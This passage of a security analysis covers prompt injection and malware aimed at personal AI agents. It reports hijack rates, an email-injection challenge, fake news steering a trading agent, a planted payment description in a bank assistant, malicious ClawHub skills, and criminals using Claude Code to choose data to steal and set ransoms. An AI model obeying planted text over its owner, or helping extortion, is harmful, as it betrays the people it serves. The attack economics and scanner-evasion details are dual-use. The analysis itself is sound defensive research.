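
Independent researchers have found much higher rates, and one of their tests covered OpenClaw. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that planted text hijacked OpenClaw in 65.0% of cases when it ran on GPT-5.2, 59.1% on GPT-5.4 and 12.5% on Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks that sent confidential correspondence to the wrong person were among the most effective, succeeding in up to 88.2% of cases on GPT-5.2. *INFUSE* (2026), a test from October, found an average rate of 19.6% across models. The models openly refused to follow the planted text in at most 1%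 of runs.

OpenClaw's owners choose which model it uses, and on these figures an owner with GPT-5.2 was about five times as likely to lose control of the agent as an owner with Opus 4.6. An attacker can send the same message to everyone, and the weaker models will obey it.

Muse's owners have less information about this risk. In June 2026, three months before Muse launched, VentureBeat compared what the large AI companies publish about prompt injection. Meta's figures came from a public test of its protective software, not of Muse. The software cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.6% to 1.75%.

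### Six thousand e-mails and no leak

In the best-known test of a personal agent, the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval gave his OpenClaw assistant an e-mail address and a file of secrets, then invited the public to make it reveal them. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 e-mails. Some posed as administrators or claimed there was an emergency, and several tried other languages. The assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of security instructions, never revealed the secrets.

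Irarrázaval became less worried about prompt injection as a result. But for an attacker who can send millions of messages, 6,000 failures leave a lot of room. If each e-mail had the same independent chance p of success, the chance that all 6,000 would fail is

(1 − p)<sup>6,000</sup>

This is 5% when p is about 0.05%. By the usual statistical standard, the challenge therefore rules out success rates above 0.05%, or one in 2,000, but not lower ones. At 0.05%, a million messages would hijack 500 agents.

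That would be enough for a criminal to profit. The hypothetical mass attack breaks even at a success rate of 0.0025%, and 500 hijacked agents would bring the attacker $100,000. Irarrázaval would have needed about 120,000 e-mails, all of them failed attacks, to rule out the break-even rate.

Even the limit of 0.05% is too confident, because the e-mails weren't independent:

- The assistant at first read e-mails in batches. If a batch began with obvious attacks, the assistant treated everything after them with more suspicion. Irarrázaval later changed the set-up so that it read each message afresh.
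- After about 500 e-mails, it wrote in its memory that the messages were probably a coordinated security exercise. People had also written to congratulate it on its fame.
- Many e-mails came from the same people. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes, and if the first fails, the other 19 probably will too.

If each of the 2,000 people had only one good idea, the challenge counts as 2,000 tries instead of 6,000, and the limit rises to 0.15%, or 1,500 hijacked agents per million messages.

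Repeated attempts to attack a model can be far from independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack on Opus 4.5, an earlier Claude model, succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Independent attempts would have succeeded 38% of the time within ten and 99% within 100. Some situations are evidently much harder to attack than others, and an attacker who has failed many times is probably facing one of the hard ones.

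Irarrázaval's assistant may have been one of those. It had instructions not to reply to e-mails because replying would have cost too much, so an attacker first had to persuade it to answer and couldn't learn from its replies. Irarrázaval thinks a 20-message conversation would be more dangerous than 20 separate attempts. A personal agent that answers its owner's mail would allow such a conversation.

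The same model, Opus 4.6, did worse when it operated a computer through its screen without safeguards. According to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's own report, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. In a coding test, every attempt failed. The result of the e-mail challenge is therefore evidence about one model, with one set of instructions, doing one job. Asking for a file called "secrets" is also conspicuous. A message that asks for something close to the agent's normal work, such as forwarding an invoice, would probably be harder to recognise.

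Irarrázaval, the assistant's owner, paid more than $500 for the model to read the failed attacks, about eight cents per e-mail. Sending each of the Storm spammers' e-mails through a hired service would have cost about a thousandth of that. Google also suspended the assistant's e-mail account for three days because the traffic looked like fraud. Anyone who dislikes an agent's owner could do this much harm without hijacking the agent, though an ordinary spam filter would stop many of the messages.

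### One post for many agents, one transfer for one customer

An attacker can aim planted text at everyone or at a single person. *Fake News, Real Crashes* tested the first kind of attack by giving a share-trading agent real market data mixed with invented news. Planted instructions changed the agent's decision in 14% of trials, and false news changed it in 62%. Two short false reports, one about a chief executive's arrest and the other about a finance chief who had admitted to inflating revenue, changed the decision every time for all 15 shares tested.

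Those results are for GPT-4o-mini, an old, cheap model, but GPT-5 still changed its decision in 45% of cases when tested against five of the strongest attacks. One public post can reach every agent that follows the same news, so each extra victim costs the attacker nothing. However, the attacker has to write a separate post for each company, because a report about one company rarely affected decisions about another. The attacker would also need a way to profit from the trades.

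An attacker can plant a lie that the agent believes and relies on when it does what its owner asked. Strictly speaking, this isn't prompt injection. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) argues that such lies get past defences that look for hidden commands, because they contain no command. In a test of 19 models from mid-2025 or earlier on 60 invented situations, the models passed the false information on to the user in 62% to 98% of cases. Telling an agent that a fake shop offers the cheapest flights could earn a criminal as much as ordering it to buy there. Neither Google's scan nor that of Khodayari and colleagues would count the fake shop, so their figures leave out a kind of attack that may work more often than the one they measure.

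An attacker can reach one chosen person for two cents. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test by the security company Blue41 on the AI assistant of bunq, a Dutch online bank with more than 20 million customers. The tester sent a customer €0.02 and planted text in the payment description. When the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions, it read the planted text and showed the customer a fake request to log in again, inside the bank's own app.

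The bank's filters caught a crude version of the text but not one that resembled an ordinary payment description. This was a controlled test, and bunq has since fixed the flaw. The assistant didn't move any money, so a real attacker would still have had to get the customer to type in a password. But the customer would have seen the request in a place they trusted, and it could have mentioned real transactions that an outside phisher wouldn't know about.

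The attacker would need only an account number and two cents, and wouldn't have to research the customer, since the assistant already had the details. Two cents is still at least 250 times the price of a spam e-mail in the Storm era. Sending the transfer to a million customers would cost €20,000. The attacker would first need a million account numbers, and the scheme would fail if the bank noticed a million nearly identical payments.

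## Which agent users have been attacked so far?

The attack on bunq's assistant was a test, but criminals have also attacked real agent owners. The best-documented cases involve people who ran OpenClaw or a coding assistant on their own computers. Some installed a malicious skill, and others had their computers infected by an infostealer that copied their agent's files along with other data. The criminals seldom chose these people individually. They left malware where agent users were likely to come across it and stole what they could from whoever ran it.

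### The campaign on ClawHub

*ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill on ClawHub to 27 January 2026. The skill posed as a trading bot for Polymarket, a betting market that runs on cryptocurrency. Attackers published three more over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, and one of those accounts, hightower6eu, uploaded 354 of them.

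The security company Koi made the campaign public on 1 February. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, which according to SC Media was every skill on ClawHub at the time. Of the 341, 335 used the same trick to install Atomic Stealer, an infostealer for Macs. The next day, VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, reported in *From Automation to Infection* (2026) that it had examined 314 skills from hightower6eu and found all of them malicious. Koi and VirusTotal probably counted many of the same skills.

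Most of these skills contained little or no malware themselves. Each came with documentation for a plausible tool, sometimes 500 to 700 lines long, which Antiy thinks an AI probably wrote. The set-up instructions were to first install a helper program, which was the malware. Because the harmful part was an instruction, no antivirus program flagged VirusTotal's example, a supposed Yahoo Finance tool.

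Antiy sorted the skills by the people they would attract. Wallet trackers and trading tools would appeal to crypto owners, Gmail connections to office workers, and video summarisers to people who work in social media. Attackers gave other skills names one letter away from "clawhub" to catch people who mistyped it. Skills aimed at different groups could install the same infostealer. Trend Micro found that it collected the Mac's password, documents, notes, stored certificates and a password manager's vault files. Antiy also lists browser passwords, Telegram sessions and crypto wallets.

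For most victims, the agent was only the reason they visited ClawHub, and the malware would have taken much the same from someone without one. Antiy describes one exception, malware posing as a weather assistant that copied OpenClaw's file of keys for paid AI services and sent it to the attacker.

Download counts are the closest thing to a count of victims. Antiy found 60 malicious packages from another account that were still available on 5 February and had 14,285 downloads in total, or about 238 each. That is high for ClawHub, where most skills had between 30 and 60, according to Hu, Shang and Zhang (2026) in *Red Skills or Blue Skills?*. But Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) warn in *Technical Report*, a study by the security company Snyk, that publishers can inflate the numbers. A download also doesn't always lead to an infection. In Trend Micro's account, macOS rejected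 the helper program, so the owner had to override the warning and then type a password into a fake dialogue box.

An attacker could make money even if nearly everyone stopped at one of those steps. Publishing on ClawHub required only a GitHub account at least a week old, and IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) reports that a common infostealer rents for as little as a few hundred dollars a month. If the rent is $300 and each infected computer earns what the Russian market took in per person, $5.50 to $7.30, the attacker would recover the rent after infecting 41 to 55 computers, or about one for every 300 of those 14,285 downloads. A single victim with a large crypto balance could cover the rent many times over.

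### Why the counts differ

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from less than 0.2% to about 17%, and automatic labelling puts it above 30%. The 17% figure, cited by Unit 42, comes from the security company Bitdefender's analysis of OpenClaw skills in the first few weeks after the platform's release. The lowest comes from *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied two other catalogues, mostly used by people with coding assistants such as Claude Code.

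| Researchers | Catalogue and date | Malicious skills | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, reported by The Hacker News | ClawHub, about 1 February | 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) | Skills an audit of the whole catalogue judged malicious |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, 3 February | 76 of 3,984 (1.9%) | Only skills that a person had checked and confirmed |
| Antiy | ClawHub, 5 February | 1,184 packages | Everything malicious ever uploaded, including deleted packages |
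| Hu and colleagues | ClawHub, 18 March | Over 30% of 26,502 | Skills that automatic checks labelled suspicious or malicious |
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) | Skills that misbehaved in a test and that two reviewers judged deliberate |

Koi and Snyk examined the same catalogue within days of each other, so the gap between Koi's 341 and Snyk's 76 comes mainly from how they checked. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged, and they describe 76 as an incomplete total. The scanner found at least one critical problem in 534 skills, so the true total could be as high as Koi's figure. Antiy's 1,184 may include several versions of the same skill, which Snyk counted once.

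The 30% figure is the weakest evidence of crime. Hu and colleagues found that many of the publishers with the most flagged skills were companies that meant no harm. Automatic checks flagged their skills as risky for running code or contacting outside services, which useful skills often must do.

Liu and colleagues applied the strictest test. Their scanner flagged 4,287 suspicious skills, which they ran in isolated test machines with fake passwords as bait. Of these, 762 did something worrying, and two researchers reviewed them independently before confirming 157 as malicious. Each run lasted at most a minute, so the test would have missed malware that waits longer. When the researchers rechecked a tenth of the rejected skills by hand, 1.9% were attacks. At that rate, they missed about 80 in all, which would bring the total to around 235, or 0.24%. That is still only a fiftieth of the rate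 Koi found on ClawHub. The true number could be higher, because 93% of the rechecked skills contained triggers that hadn't fired during the test.

ClawHub's rate was so high mainly because a few people uploaded packages in bulk. Two accounts uploaded 90% of the packages Antiy counted. In the catalogues that Liu and colleagues studied, one actor made 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%) by copying a single template and changing the brand on each. The 85 brands came from 15 industries, including finance and healthcare. All 85 skills contained the same 26 lines of text, including a promise never to transmit the user's credentials.

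Once an attacker has a template, making another skill takes almost no extra work, so the number of malicious skills is a poor guide to the number of criminals or victims. Antiy describes one ClawHub publisher, zaycv, as having carried out targeted attacks. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues traced a series of more than 40 similar skills to a party that generated them with a program, and gave one of zaycv's skills as the example. A series that large is what one would expect of a mass attack, since someone who wanted to reach a particular person would hardly need 40 skills.

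### The skills that got past screening

ClawHub responded to the February reports by scanning published skills with VirusTotal and a second tool, ClawScan. Unit 42 studied the catalogue between February and May and still found five malicious skills that nothing had blocked. OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

Three of the five spread malware in much the same way as before. Two posed as assistants for TradingView, a website where traders follow prices, and installed a Mac infostealer. An attacker padded the third with 22 megabytes of filler, apparently because many scanners skip very large files.

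The other two made money without stealing passwords. One, called money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and crypto exchanges to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It made the agent recommend products through the publisher's referral links, so the publisher could collect commissions. The publisher could change the list of about 60 products at any time without touching the installed skill. Referral programmes pay openly, so the publisher doesn't have to launder the money, which is the hardest part of the business. The agent's owner loses only the benefit of good advice, and would have little reason to suspect that the advice was bad.

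The last one, letssendit, made agents pay Solana, a cryptocurrency, into its publisher's wallet to join the launch of a new coin. The publisher would buy coins at the lowest price before the agents got any, and could then sell them to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Because the agents sent the money themselves, the publisher didn't need stolen keys or money mules. Unit 42 doesn't say how many agents joined or how much they paid.

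Four of the five skills were about trading or personal finance. Five cases are too few to show what most attackers prefer, and they include only skills that had passed ClawHub's screening. The same approach has since spread to users of other products. In November, Gizchina's *Fake Claude Code Plugins Are Stealing Passwords and GitHub Credentials* (2026) reported that criminals were using fake skills and plugins to steal from developers who use Claude Code.

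Some people acquired an agent without choosing to. Krebs on Security describes an attack on Cline, a coding assistant whose makers used an AI to sort incoming bug reports. On 28 January, an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report, and the AI followed it. By exploiting several more flaws, the attacker slipped a package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw with full access to the machine on thousands of developers' computers. Krebs mentions no theft from these computers.

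### From one stolen folder to a regular target

On 13 February 2026, an infostealer copied files from a user's OpenClaw folder, according to Paubox's *First infostealer malware caught stealing OpenClaw AI agent credentials*. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealer infections, discovered the theft and thought the malware was probably a version of Vidar, which criminals have used since 2018.

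The files contained an access token for the agent and the cryptographic keys that identify the owner's device. The thief also got the agent's memory and the file that describes how it should behave (Paganini, 2026, *Hackers steal OpenClaw configuration in emerging AI agent threat*). Hudson Rock warned that a thief could use the token to connect to the agent remotely if the owner had left it open to the internet. The reports don't establish that this thief did so.

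It is not entirely clear whether the malware was looking for agents. Hudson Rock said that it had no component designed for OpenClaw and "inadvertently struck gold" during a general sweep for sensitive files. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim’s Digital Life* quotes the company as saying that the sweep covered folder names "like .openclaw". If that name was on the malware's list, whoever wrote the list had agents in mind. Either way, nothing suggests that the thief targeted this victim specifically. A month later, Intel 471's *OpenClaw* (2026) still described malware adapted to steal OpenClaw's files as a future possibility.

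Malware that looks for agents' files has since become common, although the files are mostly those of coding agents. *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* (Rubín) reports that over three months, the security company Gen Digital detected two infostealers, Amatera and Remus, on the computers of tens of thousands of its customers. Remus looks for data from Claude, Cursor and OpenCode, and Amatera for data from two other coding tools. These are detections, so Gen's software may have stopped many of the thefts. They are also a small share of all infostealer detections, which Gen makes on more than 500,000 users' computers every month.

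*New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) describes how one program changed what it steals. Early versions of Aoki took browser data, crypto wallets and password managers. By October, Symantec's researchers had found versions that also took keys and login tokens for Claude, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and GitHub Copilot. Symantec concluded that criminals now value AI credentials as highly as payment cards and crypto wallets. That seems too strong, because adding another folder for the program to search takes almost no effort. IntelFusions reports that, in data studied by the security company Wiz, AI services accounted for only about 5% of the keys and tokens that infostealers took, compared with 46% for Amazon's cloud.

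Neither Rubín nor Coker names OpenClaw among the targets, but its users could still be targeted. Rubín explains that many infostealers fetch their list of folders from a server, so their operators can add a newly popular agent and begin collecting its files from computers they infected months ago.

The infections still appear to be indiscriminate. SOCRadar's *The AI Agent Credential Crisis* (2026) analysed logs from 2025 that contained logins for AI and developer services. India had the largest share of victims, just over 10%, and the United States had just under 6%. The ranking followed population and internet use, not spending on AI. Buyers chose among the victims afterwards, as in the Russian market.

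Game downloads are a typical source of infostealers. One of the infected computers in Okta's August sample belonged to someone who had downloaded a doctored copy of a strategy game. Wiz saw malware posing as Roblox and as an add-on for the game Valorant, and took this as a sign that attackers were targeting developers' personal computers. A simpler explanation is that many people play these games and some of them write software. SOCRadar points out that a family member sharing the developer's computer may have downloaded the malware.

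### Customers of the large providers

People who use an AI company's hosted product can lose their accounts in the same way. In Okta's sample, 404 of the 5,871 infected computers, or about 7%, held login tokens for Anthropic's services. They held 561 of these tokens in total, and 164 hadn't expired when the seller released the data.

In late August, Anthropic warned customers that criminals were using stolen login cookies to enter Claude accounts and use up the owners' paid allowances (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Warning*). According to SOCRadar, malware had taken the browser passwords and cookies of one customer who received the warning, but the thief's attempt to use the Claude account failed.

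Criminals also targeted people who were trying to install Claude's desktop program. On 21 and 22 July, they bought advertisements on Bing that sent people searching for the program to a fake installer. The malware could steal passwords, files and payment card details. PYMNTS's *Hackers Target Claude Accounts With Malware That Steals Login Sessions* cites the security company Huntress's figures of roughly 7,100 downloads and at least 29 compromised organisations. Because the criminals chose their targets by search term, everyone who typed it was a possible victim. Claude's own protections could not help because the malware was on the victims' computers, not in Anthropic's cloud.

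### Open control panels

Jamieson O'Reilly's quick search found hundreds of open OpenClaw panels, but the security company SecurityScorecard found hundreds of thousands of exposed installations, according to The Hacker News. If that figure is right, leaving OpenClaw open to the internet was a common mistake.

O'Reilly and SecurityScorecard may have counted different things. O'Reilly's panels were open to any visitor, but an installation can be reachable from the internet and still require a token for access. SecurityScorecard was concerned that flaws in the program could let attackers run their own commands on such machines.

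Both figures count the installations that outsiders could reach, not the number that intruders entered. Searching for these installations takes little effort, and a panel that reveals stored keys offers an immediate reward, so someone has probably tried to exploit them. The owner could easily miss an intruder who copied the keys and left. The evidence of abuse is therefore much weaker for open panels than for skills and infostealers, but that doesn't mean the panels are safe.

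An open installation also makes other thefts worse. The token that the infostealer took in February could be used to control the agent remotely only if the owner's installation was reachable. An owner who had left it open could therefore lose control of the agent as well as the files.

### Confirmed losses

Most of the sums that victims have confirmed are for stolen AI access. Okta lists three recent cases: nearly $1 million for one organisation, $600,000 in credits for an organisation that tests AI, and the software architect's $25,000 bill. Two of the three victims were organisations, and Okta doesn't say that any of them ran a personal agent. These amounts are what the victims were charged, not what the thieves earned.

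There is little published evidence of agent owners' financial losses beyond the misdirected coins that Schneier and his co-authors mention. VirusTotal and Unit 42 describe what the ClawHub malware could steal, but don't say how much any owner lost. The published evidence shows that criminals reached agent owners and copied valuable things from them, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much money they took, either from a typical owner or in total.

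This is partly because different people see different parts of the attack. A malware researcher sees the skill or the stolen file, while the bank or crypto exchange sees the missing money. The victim may be the only person who could connect the two, but someone whose wallet is emptied in March may not think of a weather skill installed in January. Victims of money-radar would have no missing money to report.

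### What the victims have in common

The people at risk appear to have been early adopters who ran agents on their own computers, many of whom were developers or owned cryptocurrency. Attackers may prefer people with these traits, or these may just be the traits of the people who were using agents.

Early adoption is almost useless for distinguishing the OpenClaw users who were attacked from those who weren't. OpenClaw was less than three months old when the ClawHub campaign began, so all its users were early adopters.

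Running the agent on one's own computer matters more, because a skill there can use the owner's files and permissions. But the difference between these owners and other users is smaller than it appears in the record. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, so no Muse user could have been a victim in the spring. Outsiders can also download and examine skills from ClawHub, but they can't search Meta customers' accounts for signs of a hijack.

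Developers probably made up a large part of OpenClaw's users. Hu and colleagues classed more than 30% of ClawHub's skills as developer tools, and the next largest category had 12.1%. If a third of users were developers, a third of victims would be too, even if attackers didn't single them out.

Developers might nevertheless fall for these attacks more often. Most of the malicious ClawHub skills relied on tricking the owner into pasting a command into a terminal, a window for typing instructions to the computer. Antiy argues that people without technical skills often can't find that window, which protects them. Engineers know how to follow the instructions, and they are used to installing extra components before a new AI tool will work.

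That protection may not last as agents spread to ordinary users. Unit 42 describes skills whose set-up instructions the agent could carry out itself, without the owner opening a terminal. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found prompt injection in 91% of the malicious skills they confirmed, and think it is there to make agents accept code that a person would refuse. An owner who doesn't know what a terminal is might be easier to rob this way than an engineer, who would recognise a suspicious command.

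The evidence that attackers prefer crypto owners comes from the lures they use and what their malware steals. The first malicious skill was a trading bot, and Unit 42 mentions an early group of skills that sent owners' private crypto keys to the attackers. But Snyk found direct access to money in 10% of malicious skills and 8.7% of all skills on ClawHub. With 76 malicious skills, that is a difference of about one skill.

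However, direct access to money is a poor test of whom a lure targets. A fake wallet tracker that tells the user to install a helper program doesn't need access to a wallet. A better test would compare the share of malicious skills with crypto themes to the share of all skills with crypto themes, but neither VirusTotal nor Antiy counted the skills by topic. VirusTotal's examples also include social media tools and updaters. The lures suggest that attackers wanted crypto owners among their victims but were also willing to target other users.

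The choice of malware is better evidence that attackers had a particular group in mind. The 335 skills Koi found delivered an infostealer for Macs, although more than 98% of the infected computers in SOCRadar's logs ran Windows. The logs come from a different population, and some ClawHub skills also had instructions for Windows. Still, a criminal who only wanted as many infections as possible would be unlikely to start with Macs. The people behind ClawHavoc seem to have known what sort of computer OpenClaw's users owned, even though they knew nothing about individual users.

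Which victims we know about also depends on the security companies that report them. Gen Digital can count only its own customers, and Huntress's 29 victims are organisations, although private individuals may have downloaded the same installer. Companies that sell protection for agents also gain from alarming numbers. Snyk released its scanner with its report, and Palo Alto Networks, which owns Unit 42, now lists Koi's software among its products. Their evidence about particular skills is strong, because other researchers could examine the same files, and the catalogues removed 147 of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported. Their evidence about who has been attacked overall is much weaker. An owner whose agent made a payment because of a planted e-mail would find no malware or malicious skill, and might assume the agent had made a mistake.

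## Can attackers now afford to tailor an attack to everyone?

The criminals who filled ClawHub with malicious skills knew nothing about the people who installed them. Herley's argument implies that they had no reason to learn about them, because studying a person takes labour and most people aren't worth it. In May 2025, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic and seven co-authors argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models would soon make it cheap enough to study almost anybody.

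### Breadth or depth

Carlini and colleagues describe the choice between mass and tailored attacks as one between breadth and depth. Attackers almost never manage both, because tailoring an attack to each victim takes skilled people.

The paper's formula for what an attack is worth is

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a weakness and building the attack

Finding a flaw in a program with 10,000 users is easier than in one with 10 million, but it isn't 1,000 times easier, so criminals concentrate on popular software. They also treat all their victims alike. Ransomware suits them because nearly everyone wants their files back, and the same demand works on every computer. But ransomware is rarely the most profitable attack on a particular victim. Someone with good backups won't pay for lost files, but might pay a lot to keep one message private.

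A language model could lower the cost of finding a weakness, which would make software with few users worth attacking. It could also raise the profit per victim by searching each person's data for whatever that person would pay most for.

### What the experiments cost in 2025

The researchers tested the idea on half a million e-mails from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. An ordinary scanning tool, which cost $1.50 to run, found just over 300 passwords, but almost a third of the items it flagged were wrong. Cheap language models cost $60 to $100 for the same job, but found over 600 passwords and were right more than 95% of the time. If checking for mistakes cost nothing, the extra expense would be worth it to a criminal who could get more than 40 cents for each password. People e-mail passwords less often now, so a modern mailbox would probably contain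 fewer.

The models also worked in other languages. When the researchers translated a sample of the e-mails, the ordinary tool found less than a tenth as many passwords in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin as in English. The number the model found changed by at most 6%.

Looking for blackmail material was more expensive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each employee's mail and described the people they wrote to. By comparing many e-mails, it worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague, and it recognised his wife by their messages about groceries and errands. Analysing the whole collection cost several thousand dollars, and no other model the researchers tried could do it reliably. A blackmailer who found only this one secret would have had to extort that much to break even.

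The cost of searching other kinds of data varied widely. A model processed audio from 680 of Enron's calls and meetings for at most $15 and found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company. A search of a million pictures from the web would have cost about $10,000, at roughly a cent per picture. It found 12 that contained sensitive financial information, which works out to more than $800 for each.

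Researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for flaws in 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real and three were serious. The search cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting the time people spent checking all 54 reports. The researchers thought such a search wouldn't be profitable, because companies with millions of users paid an average of only about $500 for reports of this type of flaw, and a flaw in an obscure extension would be worth less to an attacker.

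ClawHub's skills resemble these extensions, since most had only a few dozen downloads. At the same $1.35 each, searching all 26,502 skills that Hu and colleagues counted in March would have cost about $36,000. An attacker could then exploit skills that honest people had written carelessly, without publishing any of their own.

The experiment closest to hijacking a personal agent took place on the website of a large international bank. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting through code of the kind an attacker might plant in the page, was told to send $500 to a given account. It navigated the site in 11 clicks and seven text entries, at a cost of $3. The real bank asks customers to confirm transfers to new recipients, so the attack would have failed there, but no one had to write a program specifically for its website.

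### What the same work would cost now

Carlini and colleagues concluded that their attacks were probably still too expensive to profit from, but wouldn't be for long. They cite an estimate that the price of a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years, depending on the task. At those rates, prices would have fallen by a factor of 3 to 36 between May 2025 and December 2026. The table shows the original costs divided by those factors.

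| Task | Cost in 2025 | Projected cost, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search the Enron e-mails for passwords | $60–100 | $2–31 |
| Search them for blackmail material | Several thousand dollars (here, $3,000) | $80–940 |
| Look for flaws in 200 browser extensions | $270 | $7–85 |
| Make one transfer on a bank's website | $3 | 8–94 cents |

These are projections from a trend, not measured costs. At the low end of the projections, searching for passwords with a language model would cost almost as little as it did with the old tool. Searching for blackmail material would cost between 55 cents and $6.30 per employee, compared with $20 in 2025.

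Criminals who use stolen or resold AI access may pay much less than that. An attacker who hijacks an agent may not have to pay for a model at all, because the agent can read its owner's mailbox at the owner's expense if it follows the attacker's instructions.

### Three costs that fall

Attackers first save labour in choosing whom to attack. According to PC Gamer's *Google has published a list of ways AI is currently being used*, Google described criminals and spies using language models to learn about potential targets in February 2026, and thought that the models could replace the manual labour of profiling victims. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gave examples of attackers asking models to map the staff of large companies, particularly in finance, security and human resources, so that they could write phishing messages to people with access to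 sensitive data. One attacker tried to find out the exact model of computer that a particular person used.

All of this still depends on what outsiders can find out, and a private person's bank balance isn't public. If a hijacked agent reports what its owner has connected to it, the attacker no longer faces that obstacle or needs Herley's clues.

The second cost is writing the message, which had already fallen to a few cents each in the trial by Heiding and colleagues. A model that gets into an account has better material to work with than a web search could provide. Carlini and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that it could find contacts the victim has authority over and write to them in the victim's style. A personal agent may already have written to those people on its owner's behalf.

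The third is working out how to profit from each victim, which used to require a person to read stolen mailboxes one at a time. The Enron experiments suggest that a model can do this, though 198 of the 210 pictures it flagged as financially sensitive were not.

Carlini and colleagues argue that such failures matter little to criminals, since an attack that fails 10% of the time loses only 10% of its value. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) go further in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, arguing that an agent that can probe thousands of targets needs only a small success rate to be profitable. Both arguments depend on failures being cheap. If a person has to check every lead, checking 198 false ones out of 210 could cost more than running the model.

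### The break-even at $2 per target

In the earlier illustration, a tailored attacker spent $150 of labour on each agent owner and succeeded one time in 20, so each victim had to bring in $3,000 on average. Suppose that a language model reduces the cost to $2 and the success rate stays the same. Each success now costs

$2 ÷ 0.05 = $40

and any victim from whom the attacker can keep more than $40 is profitable. The table shows how the other figures change. As before, the attacker has $5,000 to spend, and the mass attacker with the same budget makes a profit of $15,000.

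| | $150 per target | $2 per target |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 33 | 2,500 |
| Expected victims | 1 or 2 | 125 |
| Average needed from each victim to break even | $3,000 | $40 |
| Average needed to match the mass attacker | $12,000 | $160 |
| Share of owners who must have $30,000 in coins for random targeting to pay | 1 in 10 | 1 in 750 |

The last row matters most for people who think they aren't worth an attacker's time. If one owner in 100 has $30,000 in coins, as in the earlier illustration, an attacker who picks people at random gets back an average of $15 per target. That is a heavy loss if each attack costs $150 and a large profit if it costs $2. If only one owner in 10,000 has the money, the attacker still needs a clue to who has it. At $2 per attack, that clue only has to be about 13 times as common among owners with the money as among the others, compared with 1,111 times at $150.

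Low costs also let attackers profit from unreliable information. Suppose an attacker has hijacked 10,000 agents, one of which belongs to an owner with $30,000 in cryptocurrency, and 1% of the other agents wrongly report a wallet. The attacker then has 101 leads, only one of them real. If following up the real lead succeeds half the time, the expected return is $15,000. Pursuing all 101 leads at $150 each would cost $15,150, more than the expected return. At $2 each, it would cost $202, and the attacker could expect a profit.

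The $40 threshold is low enough to include many ordinary people. At the invented rates used earlier for an agent that can make payments, a thief keeps a fifth of the bank balance, or $440 from a $2,200 account. An attacker spending $150 per target would have ignored that owner, but for one spending $2, $440 is 11 times the $40 needed to break even. An agent that holds only credentials to sell is closer to the threshold but below it, at the earlier estimate of $25 to $36 after allowing for unsold stock.

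The $2 cost per target is one of the two most doubtful assumptions, because it covers almost no human work. At the average American wage, which Heiding and colleagues used to value the labour of phishing experts, $2 pays for about three and a half minutes. If an attacker has to spend half an hour on each target, the cost rises by $17 and the break-even value rises to $380.

The 5% success rate might also be too high. Tailored messages won't work as well if everyone receives several a day, or if better models ignore the planted text. At 0.5%, the attacker would need $400 from each victim to break even. But the rate would have to fall to about one in 1,500 before the attacker needed $3,000 from each victim again.

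### What criminals have automated so far

The best-documented case of AI doing all three jobs targeted organisations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against at least 17 of them in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude scanned thousands of the gateways that staff use to log in from home, helped the criminal break in, and decided which data to steal. It then analysed the victims' finances to set ransoms of between $75,000 and $500,000.

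Claude also drew up "profit plans" that compared ways of making money from each victim. The options included blackmailing the organisation, selling its data, and threatening individuals named in that data, who were the organisation's largest donors in the example Anthropic reconstructed. Anthropic describes the demands but not what anyone paid. The case therefore shows that a single criminal could tailor extortion to many victims, but not how much more the criminal earned by doing so.

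The same report describes a criminal who used Claude to analyse infostealer logs and profile the victims. Profiling is the step most likely to affect agent owners, because an infostealer copies an OpenClaw folder along with everything else, and the criminal must then choose which of thousands of infected computers to pursue.

Criminals have mostly gained speed and breadth in 2026. According to CyberInsider's summary of Google's September findings, one criminal used a group of AI agents to build and launch a credential-theft operation in less than six hours. The agents scanned for weaknesses, fixed their own errors and collected thousands of credentials. Google also found a server with a dashboard that could sort and test more than 23,800 stolen keys and passwords. The server's files included an OpenClaw folder, so the operator may have been using a personal agent to help with the crimes.

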